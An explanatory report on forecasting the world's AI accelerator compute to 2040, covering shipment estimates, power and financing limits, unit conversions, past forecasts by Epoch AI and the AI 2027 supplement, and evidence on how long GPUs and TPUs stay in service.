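# How Retirement, Shipments and Energy Change Forecasts of AI Compute Through 2040

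## What an AI compute forecast adds up

A forecast of AI compute estimates how much arithmetic the world's accelerators will be able to perform in a future year. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments and utilities need these forecasts to plan power supply, and AI researchers use them to judge how large future models can become.

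Most of these forecasts add up the chips that makers ship, subtract those that fail or get replaced, check whether there is enough power and money to run the rest, and convert the result into calculations per year. Each step uses an uncertain number, but some of these numbers affect the result more than others. For instance, doubling chip output does not raise the total in a year when no electricity is left for the extra chips. A forecaster therefore needs to know which inputs change the 2040 figure most, and under what conditions.

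### The stock equation

The core of the model is one line of bookkeeping:

stock this year = stock last year + shipments − retirements

The installed stock is all the accelerators that makers have shipped and owners have not yet retired. Forecasters usually count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Suppose the stock is 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of one year. If makers ship 25 million the next year and owners retire 1 million, the stock ends that year at 44 million.

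Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, applied this equation to Nvidia's data center chips as of early 2025. It inferred the number of chips sold from Nvidia's revenue and assumed that each chip started running three months after its sale. It also assumed that chip lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The estimated stock was about 4 million H100-equivalents. Changing the mean lifetime to 3 years lowered the estimate to about 3 million, and changing it to 9 years left the estimate at about 4 million.

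That is a small response to a threefold range in lifetimes. When shipments more than double each year, most of the stock is new, so chips old enough to retire make up very little of the total. Under the same equation, lifetimes matter more once shipments stop growing, because the stock then settles at annual shipments multiplied by service life, and doubling the service life doubles the stock.

### The H100-equivalent and the FLOP

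H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running database of shipments, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a slightly different measure, operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The choice of measure seldom matters much when comparing chips, because doubling the number of bits in each operation usually halves a chip's peak speed.

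A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts as two FLOP, as chip specifications usually do. FLOP measures the amount of calculation and FLOP per second measures its speed, but people often use the abbreviation "FLOPS" for both.

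The FLOP per second of an H100 depends on the numerical precision of the work and on whether the chip uses sparsity, a shortcut in which it skips zeros among a model's weights. NVIDIA's datasheet (2024) lists 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second for 16-bit work, but that is the speed with sparsity, as a footnote explains. Without it, the 16-bit speed is half as high, at 989. Confusingly, the 8-bit speed without sparsity is also about 1,979, half of the advertised 3,958. Anyone who converts H100-equivalents into FLOP using 1,979 as the ordinary 16-bit speed doubles the whole forecast.

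*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends counting every operation the same whatever its precision. Under that rule, a fleet that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit work can double its yearly FLOP without adding chips, so a total in FLOP needs a stated precision. The calculations below use 16-bit precision.

Peak arithmetic is also an imperfect measure of how much AI service a fleet can deliver, because running a trained model (inference) depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore understate growth in the service available to users, even if it predicts peak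 arithmetic correctly.

### Chips, power and money

The stock equation alone gives the chip-limited stock, which is the amount of compute that shipments and retirement would allow. How large this stock can get depends on what factories can produce. Dean expected the tightest production constraints through 2027 to be advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

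Power also limits the stock of AI compute. The forecaster calculates this limit by dividing the power available for AI by the power that one H100-equivalent needs. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so 14 gigawatts would run about 10 million of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the limit can rise even if the power supply doesn't. Dean projected 0.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for 2027, including the facility's overhead, and at that figure the same 14 gigawatts would run about 25 million.

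Power, measured in gigawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, while energy, measured in terawatt-hours, is the amount it consumes over a period. Sites that draw a steady 14 gigawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year consume about 123 terawatt-hours. If they averaged only 70% of that draw, they would consume about 86 terawatt-hours but still need 14 gigawatts of connections for their busiest hours. A forecaster who starts from an energy outlook in terawatt-hours must therefore assume how steadily the data centers run to work out how many chips they can hold. The timing of the electricity supply also matters. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concluded from a financial model of data centers that "time to power", the wait until a site has electricity, matters most.

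Money directly limits how many chips owners can buy, but it limits the total stock only over time, because owners don't have to buy the chips they already have again. Dean estimated the total cost of ownership at $25,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025. At that price, an illustrative budget of $500 billion covers 20 million H100-equivalents. Real budgets are now close to that size. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter add that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. According to a June 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash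 flow in the third quarter of that year. Once investment exceeds cash flow, further growth depends on savings and on outside investors and lenders.

The lowest of these limits sets the running stock:

running stock = the smallest of the chip-limited, power-limited and money-limited stocks

Teaching material from Stanford makes the same point by comparing the limits to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. In a hypothetical year, chips would allow 44 million H100-equivalents to run, power 30 million and money 50 million. The running stock would be 30 million because power is the binding limit, and doubling chip shipments would not change it. Ten percent more power would raise the stock to 33 million. Further power would keep raising it until it reached 44 million, where chips would become the binding limit.

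The *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), an open model documented by an automated analysis pipeline, follows this layout. It calculates separate limits for power, data center space and capital, then takes the minimum of these and the chip-limited stock. Like most such models, it treats the world as one pool, which can overstate the result. For example, if two regions each have chips for 10 million H100-equivalents, but one has power for 6 million and the other for 14 million, the world has enough chips and power for 20 million. Unless the chips move, only 16 million can run, because the first region lacks power for 4 million and can't use the second region's spare power.

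### From running chips to usable compute

Usable compute is the number of calculations that the running stock performs in a year. The formula is the one that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave for estimating the compute of a single training run from chip time, applied to the whole world:

usable compute = running stock × peak speed × seconds in a year × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Take 10 million H100-equivalents that run all year at 40% utilization, the rate Dean assumed:

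- Ten million chips at 989 teraFLOP per second have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
- Over the 31.5 million seconds of a year, that peak would give 3.12 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- At 40% utilization, the chips perform about 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Utilization is the least certain of the four numbers. Epoch AI prefers to count a model's operations directly when it has enough detail, because estimates from hardware usually require an assumed utilization, which may make them less accurate. No such count exists for the whole world. The 40% figure is also ambiguous, because engineers often quote utilization only for the hours when a job is running. If chips reach 40% during jobs but are idle for a fifth of the year, the annual average is 32% and the total falls to 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

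### Sold, installed, running, and one training run

Headlines about "AI compute" can refer to several quantities. Chips sold is the total of all sales to date. Epoch AI's cumulative figures are of this kind, because Epoch does not deduct retirements from its sales database. The installed stock subtracts retired chips, but it counts a chip from the day it ships, even if the chip has not been installed yet. The running stock includes only chips that are switched on in a data center.

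Many of the chips sold by a given date may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that date; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. There is little evidence on how long the delay is. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, but the full delay may be longer because chipmakers may book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery.

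The fourth quantity, the compute of the largest single training run, is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 10 million chips in the example above would perform 250 times as much in a year. Training compute for frontier language models has risen roughly fivefold a year since 2020, faster than recent growth in the world's chips, because developers have devoted a growing share of total compute to their biggest runs. The *Supply Capacity Model* ranks confusion between the largest run's compute and the total as its most important uncertainty.

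The faster trend can't be extrapolated to 2040, because the largest training run would outgrow the world's total compute. If that run used 1/250 of the world's yearly compute and grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100% in about eight years.

### Uncertain levels and uncertain growth rates

A forecast can be wrong about the current stock of chips or about how fast it grows. Epoch AI says most of its 90% ranges for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. If true shipments are 1.5 times the estimate every year, the forecast for 2040 will also be too low by a factor of 1.5. An error only in the starting stock matters less because it fades as those chips retire.

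An error in the assumed growth rate compounds each year. The table shows how an illustrative stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grows at 10% and at 30% a year.

| Years ahead | Stock at 10% a year (millions) | Stock at 30% a year (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 74 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 52 | 276 | 5.3 |
| 14 | 76 | 787 | 10.4 |

After one year, the error in the sales data makes the two paths hard to tell apart. Over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, the gap grows to tenfold. A small change in the growth rate, from 30% to about 34% a year, has the same effect by 2040 as the 1.5-fold error in level.

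Recent data leave the growth rate uncertain by far more than four percentage points. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had the total stock growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two estimates cover different periods and measure different things, but extending either rate to 2040 would still be an assumption.

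Growth rates also determine which limit binds and when. Suppose available power could run twice today's chip-limited stock, money is not a limit, and the chip limit grows 30% a year while the power limit grows 10%. Chips limit the total for the first four years, and power limits it from the fifth. By year 14, the running stock is 7.6 times today's level, compared with 39 times if chips were the only limit. If the chip limit grew 20% a year, the year-14 total would be the same because power would still be the binding limit.

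## Accelerator shipments: the sales record and two past forecasts

The stock of AI compute grows only through shipments, but no chipmaker publishes a complete count of them. The fullest public record is Epoch AI's database of estimated sales, which covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Forecasters can use it to find the current total and its recent growth rate.

### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chip counts

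Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the compute in the database and has disclosed more than the other makers. The Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe how they estimate its sales:

1. They start from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data center computing products, and assume that about 95–99% of it comes from hardware.
2. They divide this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia has told investors about each product.
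3. They divide each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips.
4. They convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100, in the quarter ending in January 2025. The researchers think buyers paid between $33,000 and $42,000 for each B200, a Blackwell chip, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's Blackwell sales were between 0.66 and 0.84 million H100-equivalents.

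Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the calculation many times with each input drawn at random from its range. They take the median result as their estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the 90% range.

Estimating Google's chip purchases takes an extra step because Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys or what it pays. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip designer that oversees their production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year, of which You and colleagues attribute roughly $12 billion to Google's TPUs. To estimate the price of a TPU, they add up the cost of its processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. They consider margins from 50% to 65% plausible,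 which would put that chip's price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

There is less evidence for the other makers. AMD reports its AI chips together with its server processors, so the researchers have to guess the split in most quarters. For Amazon, they estimated that two large data centers used by the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2 chips and settled on a total of 2.5 million. For Huawei, they chose among analysts' figures and arrived at 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may have covered only chips made entirely in China.

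The split between chip models can affect estimates of computing capacity more than total revenue does. In January 2026, the researchers revised their assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google's production moves to each new TPU. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their computing capacity by 36%, because newer TPUs provide much more compute per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, $1 million buys about 370 TPU v5e chips, equal in computing capacity to 73 H100s, or about 246 of the newer v6e, equal to 229 H100s.

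### How wide the ranges are

The width of Epoch AI's ranges varies by maker and by chip. These are its estimates for some of the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Median (thousands) | 5th to 95th percentile (thousands) | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541 | 461–638 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729 | 563–921 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51 | 24–78 | 3.3 |
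| AMD MI350X | 36 | 27–47 | 1.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150 | 125–175 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575 | none given | – |

A narrow range doesn't always mean the evidence is good. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally, because it has no revenue model for Huawei. It is least confident in its Amazon estimates, which have no ranges. The TPU v7 had just entered production, so its share of Google's spending was hard to judge.

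Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two processor dies in each chip separately. The model by You and colleagues puts the totals at 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and even the published 95th-percentile estimates for each quarter add up to only 2.97 million.

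The Blackwell ranges are therefore probably too narrow. The researchers suggest that their Blackwell prices may be too high, or that they may have assigned too much revenue to older chips. Such an error affects every quarter in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out when the quarters are added together. The estimates miss about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips and overcount older chips by about 0.3 million H100-equivalents, but the net error is only about 5% of all the compute sold worldwide by then.

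### Why delivered chips may not be running

Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are ready for installation, so its count includes some that are not yet running. Its estimate for Nvidia starts from revenue, which can include chips that no data center has received yet. Its estimate for Amazon starts from chips at known data centers and is probably closer to the number in use.

The share of sold chips that are not yet running depends on how fast sales are growing. If cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold a year, an installation delay of one quarter leaves about 20% of all chips sold to date not yet running, and a delay of two quarters leaves 37%. At 30% growth a year, the same delays leave only 6% and 12%. Installation delays therefore matter a good deal for an estimate of compute in 2026. They should matter much less for 2040 if growth has slowed by then, unless new sites have to wait years for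 power.

### The total and its growth rate

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, below the 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated for the end of 2025. Part of the difference arose because the data did not yet cover all of 2025. In late January, the database's entries added up to about 18 million, but they stopped in September 2025 for AMD, in October for Nvidia and at the start of November for Google.

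Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers took about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, the cumulative total reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026 and will reach about 49 million by the end of December. One recent figure fits this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 25% of the 7.9 million extrapolated for that quarter, close to Google's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

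In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold per quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it estimated that the compute sold per quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The January estimate's headline refers to total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

Quarterly sales that grow 3.3-fold a year increase 119-fold over four years, compared with 39-fold if they grow 2.5-fold a year. Cumulative sales were 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and by the end of 2029 they would reach about 1.8 billion at the faster rate or 0.76 billion at the slower one.

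The two estimates differ mainly because the longer window includes the 2023 surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October estimate is below the January estimate's 90% range. That range measures how precisely a single trend fits the data from 2022 onward and doesn't allow for a change in the trend. A forecast of future growth therefore needs a wider range than the regression gives.

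The more recent window is the better starting point for a forecast, because the 2023 surge began from a very small base. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips by October 2026, but recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July.

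### What changes with the unit

The number of chips sold can be a poor measure of growth in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's database, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025. The computing capacity of those chips nearly tripled, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents, because most of the chips sold in 2025 were Blackwells.

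However, H100-equivalents don't capture improvements in memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. The database also gives the B300 and B200 the same rating, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory and costs roughly 10–20% more. Memory matters for running AI agents, which have to keep long records of their work available during a task.

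The 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic inference capacity comes from the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 to account for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. If that rate and the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit compute both lasted four years, agentic inference capacity would grow by a factor almost ten times as large as 8-bit compute would.

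One year of data is too little to support such an extrapolation. The gap may also close as designers fix the memory bottleneck, because more memory helps less once arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A forecast of training compute should use peak arithmetic speed, while a forecast of how many AI agents the world can run needs something like the new index.

Even the faster growth has not kept up with demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concluded that a shortage was likely near, especially for agents that work with long texts. Shipments therefore depend, for now, on how much the industry can produce and buyers can finance.

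### What limits output

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory have been the tightest limits on production in recent years, but capacity for both can expand quickly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected to raise its monthly packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) in December 2023 to about 34,000 in December 2024.

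Dean expected the raw capacity for packaging and memory to double each year through 2027. Newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, so Dean expected chip output to grow more slowly, by 1.65-fold a year. Chips also improve by about 1.35-fold a year for the same area of silicon. Together, these rates mean that output measured in H100-equivalents grows about 2.2-fold a year.

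Wafer supply is likely to become the limit later. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. AI chipmakers could therefore expand by taking capacity from makers of phones and other electronics. Once they have most of the capacity, their output can grow only as fast as the industry adds factories. Dean expected growth in chip output to slow to about 25% a year after 2027. Epoch AI was more cautious, projecting that advanced wafer production would grow 5–20% a year through 2030.

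Epoch AI also estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years to plan and build, and that a major upgrade of an existing one takes about two. To have a new factory running in 2031, investors would have to commit to it by about 2027, before they know what demand in the 2030s will be. They are likely to invest in stages and check the returns before committing more. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to lead times. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, five years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

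Buyers' finances may be the strictest limit in the 2030s. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, spending would have to grow 1.9-fold a year for the compute sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. After four years, spending would reach about $14 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of today's world output.

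Lenders are already financing part of the expansion. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has partnered with investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion was for a one-gigawatt project. If every gigawatt required similar financing, 20 gigawatts would require $700 billion.

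Near-term orders are strong. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 3.2 times the figure a year earlier. The doubling Broadcom predicts for 2027 would be slower growth than that.

For each limit, the table shows how yearly shipments would change over ten years if that limit alone set their growth. The growth rates come from the sources above, but extending them for a decade is only illustrative.

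| What sets the growth rate | Yearly growth in H100-equivalents shipped | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| Packaging and memory, by Dean's rates | 2.23-fold | 3,000-fold |
| Wafers, by Dean's rate after 2027 | 1.69-fold | 190-fold |
| Flat spending on chips that become 30% more cost-effective a year | 1.3-fold | 14-fold |

The first two rates can't last through the 2030s unless chips become cheaper much faster than they have so far. At the historical rate of improvement, each would require yearly spending greater than today's world output. Even the wafer-limited rate would raise yearly spending from $1 trillion to about $14 trillion. Buyers could probably afford that only if AI made the world economy much larger. A forecast to 2040 should therefore include a slowdown in shipment growth, and its timing will affect the result more than the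 exact growth rate in 2026.

### A supply shock and an investment slump

A temporary loss of production and a lasting fall in investment can look the same in the first year, but they have very different effects later. Suppose the stock is 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, makers shipped 30 million during that year, and shipments then grow 50% a year. Without retirements, the stock reaches 985 million by the end of 2032.

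If an accident halves shipments in 2028 and production returns to its previous path in 2029, the stock is 21% below the baseline at the end of 2028 but only 3% below it by the end of 2032. If an investment slump halves shipments in 2028 and they then resume their 50% growth from the lower level, the stock is again 21% below the baseline at first, but 45% below it by 2032.

How long a supply shock lasts depends on what it damages. TSMC has about 90% of its market by Dean's estimate, so few other factories could replace its output. If a disaster destroyed its most advanced factories, rebuilding them could take four to five years, and the result would look more like the slump. A slump could also cause a chip shortage later, because chipmakers would postpone new factories while demand was weak.

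The stock does not shrink in either example, because makers keep shipping chips and owners keep the ones they have. Epoch AI notes that the stock can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 report estimated that by 2030 one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run, with an 80% interval of 20 to 400 million. These figures are often mistaken for the world's total stock. To reach them, the report divided the world's AI chips among competing developers, assuming that one would own 10–40% of them and could use about 80% of its share for training after setting some aside to serve users.

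The number 100 million also appears in the report as the global production needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for that run, so the world would need to produce about 100 million if one developer could obtain 20% of them. The median forecast was instead that a single run could use 100 million.

The report projected a total of between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP per year for all the world's AI chips. It didn't convert this into H100-equivalents, but an H100 running all year at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the range corresponds to roughly 80 million to 1.6 billion H100-equivalents. If the projection was based on peak speed instead, the range is roughly 32 to 630 million. The developer shares give a similar total, because if 100 million chips are 20% of the world's AI chips, there are 500 million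 in all.

The stock would have to grow 1.9-fold a year to go from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 500 million at the end of 2030. Recent growth has been faster, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would take the stock past the top of the wider range by the end of 2030. The forecast therefore looks somewhat low so far, although a slowdown before 2030 could still bring the stock close to the forecast's center. The forecast would look much worse to someone who mistook the training figure for the world total, because the world stock passed 20 million around the end of 2025 and would pass 100 million in 2027 at the recent growth rate.

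The report cited expectations that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. That was clearly too low, as Epoch AI's database now lists about 2.7 million H100s and H200s for that year. According to the report, power would also probably limit the size of training runs before chip production did.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast from April 2025 is easier to check because it gives the world total for each year. The table compares it with Epoch AI's sales estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents.

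| Year | Dean: produced in year | Epoch AI: sold in year | Dean: total at year-end | Epoch AI: total sold by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 13 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | – | 40 | – |
| 2027 | 60 | – | 100 | – |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10% below Epoch AI's total, because two larger errors partly canceled out. The forecast started from a higher stock, with 8.5 million at the end of 2024 against Epoch AI's 6.9 million. It then had the stock roughly doubling in 2025, but the stock nearly tripled. Some of the difference in the starting stock may be because Epoch AI's database leaves out chips sold before 2022 and has no figures for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024.

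The forecast for 2026 also looks too low. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total passed Dean's year-end figure of 40 million around the start of October. Higher spending than Dean expected probably explains much of the difference. Dean expected spending on AI data centers to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI estimates that it was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

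## Accelerator retirement: how long chips stay in service

Estimates of how long an accelerator stays in service range from one year to more than eight. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "lifespan" to mean different things.

Physical failure means a chip has broken beyond repair. Economic retirement means an owner has switched off a working chip, usually because a newer one would earn more from the same space and power. Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its financial reports. Failure and economic retirement reduce the stock of chips in service, but accounting life has no direct effect on it. A company can run a chip for years after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it before then.

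### Why most chip failures don't retire the chip

One common estimate is that 9% of H100s fail each year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year at that rate.

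The 9% figure counts interruptions to a training run, and Meta may not have replaced a chip each time. Engineers can clear many faults by resetting the chip or rebooting its server, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. Epoch AI counted 268 GPU-related failures in the same run, a rate of one per chip every nine years. It treats nine years as a lower bound on the average lifespan because some of the chips probably returned to service. The run lasted less than two months, so it provides little evidence about how often chips fail at five years old.

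Records of replaced cards are better evidence. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cards were replaced in Delta, a computing system at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). The last row of the table gives that count divided by the total time the chips were in service.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
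| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Chip-years observed | about 1,100 | about 240 |
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Cards replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Cards replaced per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Delta's operators replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors logged on A100s, and one H100 for about every 900 logged on H100s. One H100 memory error ended a user's job and took the server out of service for 19 hours, but a reset fixed it. Such errors lower utilization without reducing the stock of chips. They caused little downtime overall, as Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99% of the time.

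Six replacements are too few to give precise rates. If replacements occur at random, the 90% range is about 0.1–0.8% a year for the A100s and 0.1–2.6% for the H100s. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than many commercial ones. Their average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, compared with the 60–70% that Shilov gives for AI work at cloud providers. Even if a commercial fleet lost 3% of its cards a year, 86% would still work after five years.

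The H100's memory may be a weak point. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s, mainly because an H100 has more memory. Both H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults that the chip's own repair system couldn't fix. Later chips have still more memory, so their failure rates may be higher.

### Fleets that ran for six years or longer

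Delta's records cover at most two and a half years. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, provides evidence about older chips. It had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019. Researchers at the laboratory analyzed over 100,000 chip-years of its operation.

People have drawn very different conclusions from the Oak Ridge study of Titan's GPUs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the study as showing that the GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before a failure, and therefore assumes that 30% of the world's AI compute wears out each year. At that rate, more than 80% of Titan's chips would have failed within six years.

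Failure counts from Titan imply a much lower rate. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the machine, covers 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 22% failed: 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the computer, and 3,093 by a memory error that the chip could not correct. Dividing these 4,220 first failures by 100,000 chip-years gives a rate of about 4% a year. The 2.8-year average may leave out the 78% of chips that didn't fail. If so, *GATE*'s assumption is several times too high even for Titan.

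Titan's failures also had an unusual cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that GPUs began failing in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards corroded. Chips failed more often if they ran more jobs or sat farther from the cold air, which entered at the bottom of each cabinet. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* examines the survival curves for the bottom section of the cabinets, where cooling was best. More than 95% of those chips still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest.

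According to Goedecke, Titan could have kept running, but Oak Ridge retired it to spend its money and staff time on newer hardware. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set of chips in that time.

Commercial operators have published less, but their disclosures point the same way. Goedecke reports that the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. According to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still at 100% utilization. His statement shows that some TPUs last eight years and that Google still has work for them, but not what share of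 the original chips survived.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

The shortest published estimate is that a GPU at typical cloud utilization lasts one or two years, or three at most. Shilov attributed it to a person who claimed to be a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet. Shilov could not confirm the person's identity but found the claim believable because a modern chip gives off 700 watts or more of heat.

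Goedecke traced the quote to an anonymous investor's social media post. The post showed a screenshot of what looked like an interview from Tegus, a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke argues that such experts have an incentive to sound certain, and that someone who knew Google's failure rate would probably have given it.

The claim that chips last at most three years also conflicts with the record. If it were true, AWS would have had to retire its first A100s by 2023. Delta's operators replaced less than 1% of its A100s in almost two and a half years of service. Current chips run hotter than Titan's or Summit's, so they may not last as long, but an average life of two years would require a failure rate dozens of times higher than Delta's.

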